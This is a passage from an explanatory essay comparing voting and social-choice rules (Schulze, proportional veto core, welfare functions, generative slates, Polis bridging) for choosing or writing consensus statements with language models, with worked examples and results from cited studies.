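The Schulze method compares every pair of statements by counting how many people prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others wins, but sometimes there is no such statement because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose that among 100 people A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 60, while C's direct win over A has a strength of only 55, so A finishes above C. A also finishes above B, because its direct win has a strength of 60 and B's chain through C to A has a strength of 55. A therefore wins, which in effect overrides the narrowest majority in the circle, C's win over A.

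Chooi and colleagues call the method majoritarian because of two properties. A statement that wins every head-to-head comparison must win overall. And if more than half of the voters prefer every statement in some set to everything outside it, the winner must come from that set. Three people out of five who share a favourite therefore decide the result, however much the other two dislike it and however little the three would have minded something else. Here is such a group:

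| Number of people | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |

A beats each rival by three to two, so the Schulze method picks A, which two people rank last. B is the first choice of those two and the second choice of the other three. If the aim is common ground, B looks like the better answer.

### A veto that grows with the coalition

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out a rule in 1981 that would reach B. It gives every coalition of voters a right of veto in proportion to its size. A coalition $T$, drawn from $n$ voters, can block a statement if there is a set $S$ of alternatives that every member of $T$ prefers to it, and

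$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n},$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of all the alternatives that belong to $S$. A coalition of 30 per cent of the voters needs to prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives, and one of 60 per cent needs to prefer more than 40 per cent. The statements that no coalition can block make up the proportional veto core.

Applied to the group of five, the test gives this result:

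| Statement | Coalition with the best case against it | Share of alternatives they all prefer | Share they need to exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two | 75% (B, C and D) | 60% | Blocked |
| B | The three | 25% (A) | 40% | Survives |
| C | All five | 25% (B) | 0% | Blocked |
| D | All five | 50% (B and C) | 0% | Blocked |

Only B remains. The last two rows show that the rule also removes any statement that everyone would happily exchange for another, an effect unrelated to protecting minorities.

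A language model can write an almost endless number of statements, so there may always be a slightly better text that everybody prefers. In that case, every statement is blocked and the core is empty. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, $\epsilon$, to the threshold, so that to block a statement, a coalition must prefer a share of the model's statements greater than $1 - |T|/n + \epsilon$ over it. They prove that for any positive tolerance, at least a share $\epsilon$ of what the model writes survives.

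A statement's critical epsilon is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it. Lower scores are better, and zero means the statement is in the core. In the example, B scores 0. A scores 0.15 because the two dissenters exceed their threshold by 15 percentage points. C scores 0.25 and D scores 0.5.

### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Under the veto core, the result depends on how often the model writes each kind of text. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that almost always writes a neutral summary but occasionally insults a minority. It produces 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one insult, which a slight majority prefers. The Schulze method elects the insult. Under the veto core, the insulted minority prefers 99 per cent of the alternatives to the insult, so it could block it with only two voters in a hundred. The majority can't block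 the neutral statements, because it prefers only 1 per cent of the alternatives to them.

The Schulze method fails here because it is clone-proof, the property for which the Habermas Machine's developers chose it. Adding copies of a statement does not change which kind of statement wins, so the 99 neutral texts count as one candidate, and the insult beats it. Chooi and colleagues add that this protection against copies is fragile because it covers only statements that every voter treats alike. They cite an election in which near-copies affect the Schulze result.

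Their example is persuasive about insults, but they don't work through a drawback of giving up clone-proofness. Suppose that, in the earlier group of five, the model adds a paraphrase of A, which everybody ranks just below the original. The two dissenters still prefer B, C and D to A, but these are now only three of the five statements, or 60 per cent, and the dissenters need more than 60 per cent to veto A. If the model adds a second paraphrase, the three versions of A make up half of the statements, which lets the majority of three block B. The paraphrases would have made no difference under the Schulze method.

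Whether repetition should count depends on why the model repeats itself. The number of neutral summaries is useful information if the model writes many of them because they suit most people. But language models tend to give similar answers to the same request, so the number may reflect the model's habits rather than what suits people.

Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model (one without the later training that turns it into a chatbot), which may be more politically moderate, or a model trained for the purpose. They also suggest writing statements from the points of view of randomly chosen voters.

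The last option does not put a minority on an equal footing, although it sounds the fairest. Suppose two camps make up 60 and 40 per cent of the voters, each supplies statements in proportion to its size, and each prefers all of its own statements to any of the other's. The majority can block any minority statement, because it needs to prefer only 40 per cent of the alternatives to that statement and it prefers 60 per cent. The minority needs to prefer more than 60 per cent, and its own statements make up only 40. It can therefore block a majority statement only if it also prefers more than a third of the majority's other statements to that one. If the minority's members agree on how to rank the majority's statements, the winner will come from the third or so that they mind least. The winner still takes the majority's side, but the minority gets a real concession that the Schulze method does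 not require.

### Finding such a statement by asking for vetoes

Nobody can check every coalition against every possible text. Chooi and colleagues show that a simple procedure finds a suitable statement with high probability:

1. Have the model write a large batch of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which remaining statement they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat with a new random voter until one statement is left.

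A short proof by contradiction shows that no coalition of the sampled voters can block the last statement. Suppose one could. Each time its members used a veto, they deleted a statement they liked less than the survivor, so they deleted none of the statements they all prefer to it. The statements they deleted, the statements they all prefer and the survivor would then add up to more than the whole batch, which is impossible.

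This covers the people and statements in the sample. For the result to hold for the whole population, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the batch needs to contain

$$\frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{32}{\epsilon^2\delta}\ln\frac{32}{\epsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

statements. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that comes to about 10,800 statements and as many requests for a veto. The number does not depend on the size of the population, so a country needs no more than a town. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because the number of statements and of vetoes must both grow with $1/\epsilon^2$. Their hardest case has voters evenly split between two texts, one of which the model writes slightly more often. Which text is acceptable depends on which is more common, and finding that out is like detecting a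 small bias in a coin.

Producing an acceptable statement is much easier than identifying one. With the same tolerance, 30 statements have at least a 95 per cent chance of including an acceptable one, and the sixteen drafts in one of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections have at least an 81 per cent chance. Reliably identifying an acceptable one can take thousands of statements.

Nobody can read 10,800 statements and name the worst. Chooi and colleagues note that people could compare two statements at a time instead, but covering every pair would take about 58 million comparisons. At this scale, a model would have to predict the vetoes, and the guarantee would then apply to the predicted preferences.

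The random version can also fail in a small group. In the example above, with four statements and three vetoes, there is a 22 per cent chance that all three veto requests go to members of the majority, who would delete D, C and B and leave A. A method called veto by consumption removes the luck. Everyone eats into their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed, and the last statement to disappear wins, which in the example is always B.

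### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters to compare voting rules on six American political topics, including abortion, healthcare and the Electoral College. For each election, the team took 100 fictional adults from an existing collection, each with attributes such as age, job, religion and ideology. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement on behalf of each persona, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. Each rule was given only the rankings of 20 statements by 20 voters, and the team scored its choice against all 100 voters and statements. The team ran about 40 such trials per topic.

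The table gives critical epsilon in percentage points, so statement A in the earlier example would have a value of 15. Plurality picks the statement with the most first-place rankings, the Borda count gives points for each rank, and instant runoff eliminates the weakest statement in each round.

| Rule | Average on abortion | Range of averages on the other five topics | 99th percentile on abortion |
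|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0 to 0.14 | 1.6 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 14.3 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 14.3 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.50 to 2.33 | 23.3 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 1.28 to 4.60 | 33.4 |
| A random statement | 6.09 | 0.72 to 1.08 | 31.0 |

Plurality did worse than choosing at random on every topic. The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule, but usually not by much. On abortion, the statement chosen by the Schulze method scored below one percentage point in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent for the veto rule. The gap was larger in the worst trials, where the Schulze method's choice was about as easy to block as statement A. Those trials matter more than the average to someone who wants a guarantee.

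The experiment may understate the danger, because every persona had instructions to write a "bridging" statement aimed at finding common ground. Even a random choice among these statements did well on most topics. Including a few openly partisan statements would have made the test harder.

The rankings also depended on how the team asked for them. When gpt-5-mini had to score all the statements at once, it mostly returned them in the reverse of the order it was given. The team got more sensible results by repeatedly asking for the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements. Even then, rankings made at low and medium reasoning settings correlated at 0.80, so a voter's apparent preference partly reflected the setting.

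The rules came out in the same order when the team applied them to some real rankings, including those of participants in the Habermas Machine study. This supports the general pattern but provides little evidence about lone dissenters, because members of those groups ranked only four statements in each election. To block a statement, one person in five must prefer more than 80 per cent of the alternatives to it. Even someone who ranks a statement last prefers only three of the four, or 75 per cent, so a lone dissenter in a group of five has no veto.

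In a second set of tests, a GPT model wrote a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. Chooi and colleagues conclude that these statements scored better than those chosen by many standard voting rules, including Schulze. Their published averages support this for plurality but not for Schulze. All four versions of the model scored better than Schulze on abortion but worse on the Electoral College, healthcare, the environment and trust in institutions.

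The most revealing test used voters who mostly shared an ideology. These are the averages on abortion, again in percentage points:

| What the model received | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic only | 1.03 | 1.85 | 27.75 |
| 20 statements | 0.55 | 0.95 | 23.13 |
| 20 statements and the rankings | 0.30 | 0.55 | 19.80 |
| Descriptions of 20 voters | 0.30 | 0.58 | 10.65 |
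| Veto by consumption, for comparison | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

When the model was given only the topic, its middle-ground statements suited progressives fifteen times better than conservatives. Adding 20 statements by conservative personas hardly helped. Among conservative voters, a statement chosen at random from outside the set scored 13.6, better than anything the model wrote without descriptions of the voters. gpt-5-mini also played the conservatives, so the gap may partly reflect a caricature of them. Still, critics of homogenisation would expect such a gap from a mediator that writes towards its own version of consensus. In the simulation, a vote by the members corrected the gap, at least when the statements came from the voters' own side.

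### Counting strength of feeling

Veto rules, like the Schulze method, use only the order in which people rank statements. The Habermas Machine's predecessor used predicted strength of agreement instead. Bakker and colleagues had their model write sixteen candidates, predicted how much each member would agree with each one, and picked the candidate with the highest value of

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

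where $u_i$ is member $i$'s predicted agreement and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality matters. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the plain average, which utilitarians would maximise. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, which falls sharply if anyone's agreement is very low. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the least satisfied member counts. This version takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst off.

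Here are invented scores on a scale from 1 to 7 for three drafts about the voting age:

| Draft | Amira | Bill | Chloe | Dev | Ellen | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yes to 16 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | **4.4** | 3.5 | 1 |
| Lower the age, with better teaching first | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | **4.0** | 2 |
| "Young people's voices matter" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | **3** |

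Each function picks a different draft, and the Rawlsian one picks the third, which is the emptiest. It does so because Ellen rates that draft one point higher than the second, even though the other four people lose four points between them. The veto core would choose the second draft. Dev and Ellen can block the flat yes because they prefer both alternatives, and the other three can block the platitude for the same reason. A rule that protects the person who objects most is therefore different from one that gives every coalition a proportionate say, and it encourages bland text more.

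Bakker and colleagues compared the functions in an experiment and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement that real participants expressed. This does not show that the functions are equivalent. If sixteen drafts are nearly the same, every function will select much the same text. Errors in the predictions would also blur the differences, especially for the Rawlsian function, which relies entirely on the lowest prediction. Switching to a fairer formula may therefore change nothing that the minority would notice.

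Tessler and colleagues suggest two ways to make any such rule more robust. The system could account for the uncertainty in each prediction. It could also ensure that the drafts as a whole reflect the spread of opinion in the group, so that the election includes real alternatives.

### Building the statement word by word

All these rules choose among finished texts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply fairness while the model is generating the text. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of choices made step by step. Blair and Larson represent each member by a language model given that member's opinion. They assume that the more likely this model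 is to generate a text, the more the member likes it.

Their first method produces a lottery over complete texts, with probabilities that maximise Nash welfare. Suppose three members want only statement X, two want only statement Y, and each gets a utility of 1 from their own statement and 0 from the other. If X has probability $p$, maximising Nash welfare means maximising $p^3(1-p)^2$, which gives $p = 0.6$. The minority's statement has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen.

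This lottery belongs to what economists call the ex-ante core. The idea is that a coalition with 40 per cent of the members controls 40 per cent of the probability, and no coalition should be able to do better by taking its share and leaving. Formally, there must be no coalition $S$ and alternative lottery $p'$ for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p)$$

for every member $i$ of $S$, with at least one of them strictly better off. If X won for certain, the two dissenters would get nothing, and could get 0.4 each by leaving. At 60 to 40 they can't improve on what they have.

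"Ex ante" means before the draw. Afterwards, the group publishes either X or Y, and one side gets nothing, which is an odd way to write a statement on behalf of everybody. The calculation also requires the whole tree, and even with only two options at each step, a text of 50 tokens has about a thousand trillion possible versions. Blair and Larson propose searching a smaller tree made of longer chunks, but the guarantee then covers only the texts in that tree, and they prove that the best of these can be worse than the best overall by any factor. They tested the lottery on an artificial tree of 81 sequences, with no real opinions.

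For a single statement, they switch to egalitarian welfare, again the Rawlsian standard. The most successful version, beam search, keeps four partial texts at each step, chosen by how well they suit the least satisfied member. They tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each finished statement by how improbable it was under the model standing in for the least satisfied member, so lower scores are better.

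| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

These figures overstate how well beam search performs, because the same model guided the search and scored the results. Blair and Larson ran further tests in which Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and Llama scored them. Beam search then scored 10.2, worse than the 7.7 for taking the best of five complete drafts but better than the 12.5 for the rebuilt Habermas Machine. When GPT-4.1 ranked the results on each member's behalf, the best of 50 drafts came out clearly ahead. So the search itself has no clear advantage over writing more drafts and choosing with the least satisfied member in mind.

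The statements raise a more basic doubt about the score. One question was whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Two of the five participants answered yes, and a third thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam-search statement opens by denying that this is a golden age, which contradicts two participants even though the method was meant to protect the least satisfied one. Its score measures how predictable a text is to a model given someone's opinion, and a fluent sentence on the right topic can be predictable even if that person would disagree with it. Blair and Larson compared a similar measure with the ratings of 42 people on abortion, and describe the correlation as "somewhat low", though it rose when the model was given more of a person's opinion.

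Another question was whether it is acceptable to use animals for food. One participant thought it was, but called farming unethical on the whole and wanted many of its methods banned. In this condition, beam search had a better average worst-case score than the rebuilt Habermas Machine (2.7 against 8.0, where lower is better). Yet its statement dropped this participant's view, the most demanding in the group, and contained only a call for "respect and care" and some thought for the environment. The Habermas Machine's statement kept a demand to prohibit inhumane practices.

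The original machine's statements have a different fault. On two of the three questions, they repeat one participant's paragraph almost word for word. These statements may have come from one of the weaker versions the study also tested. But neither a veto nor a welfare function would necessarily exclude a copied paragraph if the other participants found it tolerable.

### What a veto leaves out

The veto core lets a minority block the drafts it most dislikes, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen draft includes the minority's view. In a group of five with sixteen drafts, Ellen alone can block the three she ranks lowest, but the other thirteen may all omit her point about the legal age of adulthood. If one draft does include it and Amira ranks that draft among her bottom three, she can block it even if the other four would have chosen it. The rule doesn't consider why people object, so a draft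 can be blocked for an unwelcome argument as easily as for an insult.

A veto may also favour bland wording, depending on the other drafts available. If the drafts are a firm yes, a firm no and a platitude, each side in a group split three to two can block the other's text, and only the platitude survives. If there is also a draft that sets out a compromise or describes the disagreement frankly, the majority or the whole group may be able to block the platitude. Dong and colleagues found that vaguer statements lost strong support but met hardly any more opposition. A rule based on people's least favourite texts would therefore penalise vagueness less than one that rewards first choices.

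Small minorities gain power as the number of drafts grows. In a group of five, one person can block none of four drafts, but three of 16 and 12 of 64. If all 16 drafts express the same idea, though, that person can influence only the wording. Members of a minority also need to dislike the same drafts to combine their vetoes. Dev and Ellen could together block up to six of 16 drafts if they agreed on which were worst, but they may well disagree, because they oppose the change for different reasons.

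The guarantee also assumes that the rankings are accurate and sincere. In a simulated election they are the reward model's predictions, so if a dissenter's predicted ranking is wrong, their veto may be used on the wrong draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants these predictions and letting them correct any errors, which would help most with people who have unusual opinions. They also warn that participants may learn to misstate their views to influence the result. A veto gives them an obvious way to do this, by claiming to detest a popular draft that they merely like less than their favourite.

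Neither Chooi and colleagues nor Blair and Larson had people deliberate under the rules they propose. An experiment could give real groups a set of drafts, choose one by the Schulze method and one by veto, and ask the dissenters which states their objection better. The two rules would probably choose the same draft in many groups. Where they differ, the dissenters' answers would show whether blocking the worst statement also gives them one that represents their view.

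## Publishing several statements instead of one

Even a rule that gives minorities a veto produces a single text. Organisers can instead publish a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. This avoids the need for wording that suits everyone, but requires a decision about which views to include.

### How large a group must be to earn a statement

Choosing a slate of statements is like electing a committee, so it can be judged by a fairness standard for committee elections called justified representation. If $n$ people are choosing $k$ statements, a group deserves representation when it has at least $n/k$ members and they all approve of the same statement. A slate meets the standard if every such group has at least one member who approves of a statement on the slate.

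If a town wants five statements to represent the views of 100 residents on the voting age, a group of 20 is entitled to one of them.

| Residents | View | Statements owed in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Lower the age to 16 | 3 |
| 25 | Wait until schools teach politics properly | 1 |
| 15 | Keep 18, because adulthood starts there in law | 0 |

Justified representation is a weak requirement. A slate with one statement for votes at 16, one about schools and three that only a handful of people like would pass, because all 60 supporters of votes at 16 approve of the first statement and so have no further claim. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which assigns every resident to one statement, with 20 residents to each. If 20 or more residents all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must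 be assigned to a statement they approve of. One statement for votes at 16 can therefore cover only 20 of its 60 supporters. Two would leave 20 uncovered, which is enough for a claim, so the slate needs three.

The 15 residents who share Ellen's reason are too few to claim a statement of their own. They could join the five left over from the schools group, and all 20 might approve of a bare "keep it at 18", but that statement would leave out the legal argument. The group of 20 would also lose its claim if the slate included a second statement about schools, because that statement would satisfy the other five. With a slate of seven, 15 people would be enough to claim a statement, so the legal argument could be included.

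The same arithmetic applies to the original group of five. Dev and Ellen are entitled to one statement in a slate of three, provided they can agree on it, but not in a slate of two. With five statements, each member is entitled to one, so the organisers could just publish the members' own paragraphs.

### Writing a slate with a language model

Earlier methods could choose only among statements that somebody had already submitted. Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new ones, an approach they call generative social choice. For 100 people and five statements it works like this:

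1. The model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. Technically, it tries to make the twentieth-highest rating as high as possible.
2. A second use of the model predicts how each person would rate the statement, and the system assigns the 20 with the highest predictions to it.
3. The system sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with everyone who remains, until it has five statements.

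If the writing and the predictions were perfect, the result would always satisfy the balanced standard. Suppose 20 people would all rate some other text above the statements they were given. When the system set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written their preferred text. It would have chosen a different statement only if 20 people rated that statement at least as highly. The person set aside in that round was one of the 20 who gave the chosen statement such a rating, and therefore has no complaint.

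In practice, when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a statement for a large group of people, it tended to produce "milquetoast" results, probably because it was writing to satisfy everybody. It was also poor at identifying people who might agree with each other. The team therefore found like-minded people by other means and asked the model to write for them. In 50 trials with 40 people each, statements written for six like-minded people had more reliable support, according to the predicted ratings, than statements written for all 40. This is some evidence that the blandness comes from the instruction to please everyone, and that the same model can write more pointedly for a smaller audience.

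The method also has to work when the population is too large to fit in one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, a process limited to prompts covering an eighth of the population might need an exponential number of them. If preferences have some structure, random samples are enough, and the required sample size does not depend on the size of the population. Small minorities need a longer slate, but the bound on sample size rises with the fourth power of $k$, the number of statements, so doubling the length of the slate multiplies the bound by about sixteen.

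### Two tests with people

In November 2023 the team asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Participants answered four open questions and rated six example statements. The system then wrote five statements, each with a rule, a reason for it and an example. The main concerns were privacy, control by the user and truthfulness.

A fresh sample of 100 people rated the slate. The researchers matched each person to one of the five statements, 20 people to a statement, so that overall ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". This is a good result on an easy topic. Few people oppose privacy or truthfulness, so many could have been content with several of the statements.

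A later version of the paper reports a harder test, on abortion, again with 100 people supplying opinions and another 100 rating the results. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship, and favoured making it rarer by means other than the law. On a scale from 0 to 6, raters gave their assigned statement an average of 5.31. Their average across all the statements they rated was 2.74, so the statements expressed different views. A comparison slate scored 5.15, which suggests the elaborate procedure added only a little.

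Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that the slate had ignored. The largest they found was five people who gave the top rating to the comparison slate's statement that abortion should be criminalised in all cases, and a lower rating to their own assigned statement. The slate passed because a group needed 20 members to have a claim. This standard allows a slate to omit a view held by one person in twenty, however strongly they hold it.

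GPT-4o predicted people's ratings fairly well. Given a person's written answers and their ratings of four statements, it predicted their rating of a fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. For serious decisions, the researchers suggest having participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate as a further check. Organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement had the support of a large group poorly represented by the slate.

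### Sharing out words instead of statements

Publishing a fixed number of statements handles small groups badly, and giving each view equal space can also mislead readers about how much support it has. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each view satisfies ordinary justified representation, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly split.

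Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, solve both problems by dividing a word limit equally among participants. With 100 residents and 200 words, each resident controls two words. The 60 who want votes at 16 control 120 words, and the 15 who care about legal adulthood have enough for a 30-word statement, so their view is included without looking more popular than it is.

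Boehmer and colleagues' system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. It first looks for statements that people would rate very highly. If no group large enough to be entitled to a statement would rate one that highly, it lowers the required rating step by step. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that small errors by the model weaken the fairness guarantee only gradually, whereas the original proof assumed that the model made no errors.

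The tests of PROSE used three sets of online drug reviews and comments from a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The Bowling Green comments predate the city's 2025 consultation. GPT-4o scored, from 1 to 6, how well each person's assigned statement represented them.

| Data | People | PROSE | One prompt with everyone's text | Sort people into clusters, then write | Five statements of any length |
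|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 2.76 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings only | 80 | 3.87 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| Obesity drug | 80 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.79 | 2.76 |

PROSE had the highest average every time. The slates in the last column were two to three times as long as PROSE's and still did worse, partly because, with five statements, some people were assigned one that hardly fitted them. PROSE's gains were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Boehmer and colleagues describe all of them as significant, but their own figures show two exceptions, both on the obesity data.

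They also conclude that PROSE represents minority opinions effectively, because the 25th-percentile score was 3 under PROSE and usually about 2 under the alternatives. But the lowest-scoring quarter need not hold minority views, and 3 out of 6 is not a high score. The fairness check took 100 rival statements from those PROSE had written along the way, and looked for groups whose share of the budget would have covered a rival and who preferred it to what they got. It found such a group for 5 to 19 per cent of the rivals under PROSE, compared with 13 to 65 per cent under the single prompt. This choice of rivals may have favoured PROSE, which had already rejected them.

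No humans rated any of these slates. The team questioned GPT-4o one way to build the slates and another way to score them, and reports that the two methods' answers had a relatively low correlation. The team sees this as evidence of the test's independence, but it also means that at least one of the methods is poor at predicting what people want.

### Choosing among participants' own words

A slate can also consist of statements that participants wrote, which rules out any slant in a model's wording. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compares ways of choosing such statements. The main data come from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on a few written by others. Between 105 and 307 Americans answered each of six questions about protest. Remesh's software predicted the votes people had not cast.

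The researchers counted how many people approved of none of the selected opinions. On four of the questions, five opinions picked at random left out fewer than 5 per cent of people, so the selection method hardly mattered. On the other two, random selection left out more than 20 per cent.

On those two divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Popular opinions tend to have the same supporters, so adding a second one covers few new people. When the slate was very short, the methods based on justified representation left out the fewest people. With two or three opinions, the best of these methods was a new variant that also avoids near-duplicates. With somewhat longer slates, choosing the most varied opinions could do better than either standard version of these methods.

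Using these rules also led to little loss of agreement. The best-supported opinion on a representative slate had about as much support across political groups as the best one chosen by popularity. Results were similar on data from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, where participants had cast all the votes. All these tests applied the rules to old votes, so nobody has yet seen how participants would respond to the slates.

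### Bridging, and the views it leaves out

Polis and Remesh mostly highlight bridging statements, which win approval from groups that usually disagree. On Polis, participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, then ranks statements by "group informed consensus". This score is calculated by multiplying together each group's estimated probability of agreeing, with small adjustments so that a few early votes don't produce extreme scores.

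Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found such an adjustment in the part of Polis's code that decides which statements to show: it adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who vote. With the same adjustment, the consensus score is

$$C = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{S_g + 2},$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agree and $S_g$ is the number who vote. Take a group of 80 that mostly favours votes at 16 and a group of 20 that mostly does not:

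| Statement | Agree, out of 80 | Agree, out of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 72 | 4 | 76 | 0.20 |
| Schools should teach politics to everyone | 52 | 13 | 65 | 0.41 |
| Voting should start at legal adulthood | 8 | 19 | 27 | 0.10 |

The statement about schools wins, even though eleven more people support lowering the age. The smaller group can keep a statement it opposes from winning, much as it could under the proportional veto core, but here its power doesn't depend on its size, so a group of 20 counts for as much as a group of 80.

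But bridging gives the smaller group no way to get its own concern heard. Nineteen of the group's 20 members agree that voting should start at legal adulthood, yet bridging ranks that statement last. The statement's 27 supporters would be enough to claim a place on a five-statement slate, although the slate could meet that claim with another statement that some of them approve of.

Bridging scores can also be used to write a single text. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) rank responses by bridging agreement, which is a response's approval in the group that likes it least. This would put the three statements above in the same order. GPT-4 then drafts policy clauses from the highest-ranked responses. Each clause is scored by multiplying how strongly a response supports it by that response's bridging agreement. A concern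 that matters to only one group would rarely reach the draft.

Dong and colleagues used four Polis datasets to test whether bridging rewards vague statements that each side can read its own way. They found no significant association between a statement's ambiguity and its support in the less favourable group. They suggest that a statement may need to answer the question concretely before both sides will back it. The null result doesn't rule out that vagueness sometimes helps, but it doesn't support the criticism that bridging rewards it.

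A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how the software draws the groups, so a minority is protected only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose the software divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with ten members of the smaller camp in each. The proposal to lower the age would then have 38 supporters in each group and score 0.56. It would beat the statement about schools, which would still score about 0.41, even though nobody had changed a vote.

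Gelauff's findings suggest that this recognition is unreliable. Polis can report two to five groups, and it reported two in three-quarters of the consultations he examined. The software builds each grouping on the previous one as votes come in, so the result depends partly on the order of events. When he regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 cases, usually increasing. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, but Polis may well merge a dissenting group into a larger one for reasons unrelated to the dissenters' views.

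Polis reports let participants read both bridging statements and the comments that best represent each of the other groups, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*. The statement about legal adulthood could therefore appear among those comments. Together they form an informal slate with no guarantee of proportionality. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary chosen by a social-choice method than by Polis's summary.

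### What Polis consultations record

Governments, parties and campaigners have used Polis for more than a decade, and many have published the votes. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, best known for an earlier consultation on Uber, used Polis to consult people on regulating AI in Taiwan. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted online. Three days later, 44 people who had chosen to attend discussed the issue at a workshop in Taipei, using the online results as a guide.

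The report listed the statements that divided the groups as well as those they agreed on. It identified five opinion groups, the most Polis can report. With 104 voters, each group averaged about 21 people, so a few votes could noticeably change a group's apparent opinion.

The paper also proposes two measures of how discussion affects opinion. A consensus index gives the share of answers that match the majority's, and mean opinion change is the average answer after deliberation minus the average before. Neither would show how a minority fared, and nor does the group agreement index in the Habermas Machine study.

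Gelauff's larger collection covers 119 consultations with at least 100 participants each, including one by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen that drew more than 33,000 people. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 82 per cent had more agreement than disagreement. Agreement in a Polis report is therefore fairly common, and some of it reflects which statements people saw.

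For most of the period since 2018, the software was designed to show popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone had agreed with carried 121 times the weight of one that everyone had disagreed with, other things being equal. By the same formula, a statement that two of its first ten voters supported would carry about a thirteenth of the weight of one that all ten supported. A bonus for statements that separate the groups partly offsets this, but a minority's proposal could still fall out of view before most of its potential supporters had logged on. In consultations with many statements, the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent of them.

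Organisers filter statements too. They rejected about 45 per cent of those submitted, though a few very large consultations account for much of that, and participants never learned whether their statement had been accepted. Gelauff found no clear sign that organisers were singling out contested views. Rejected statements had drawn less agreement than others at the same stage, but mostly because more people had passed on them. This comparison covers only statements that had received at least ten votes before they were removed, so it leaves out any dissent that moderators rejected before participants could vote on it.

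None of this can show that people's views converged. People generally vote on a Polis statement once, in a single visit of about four minutes, so the data contain no earlier position to compare with a later one. Two groups that both back a statement about schools may have agreed about schools all along. That agreement is still common ground, but the records cannot show whether taking part changed anyone's mind, whether a differently designed consultation would have found the same agreement, or what people who never heard about the consultation would have said. To find out, organisers would have to assign people at random to different versions of the process and include some who did not take part at all.

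### The decision a slate leaves open

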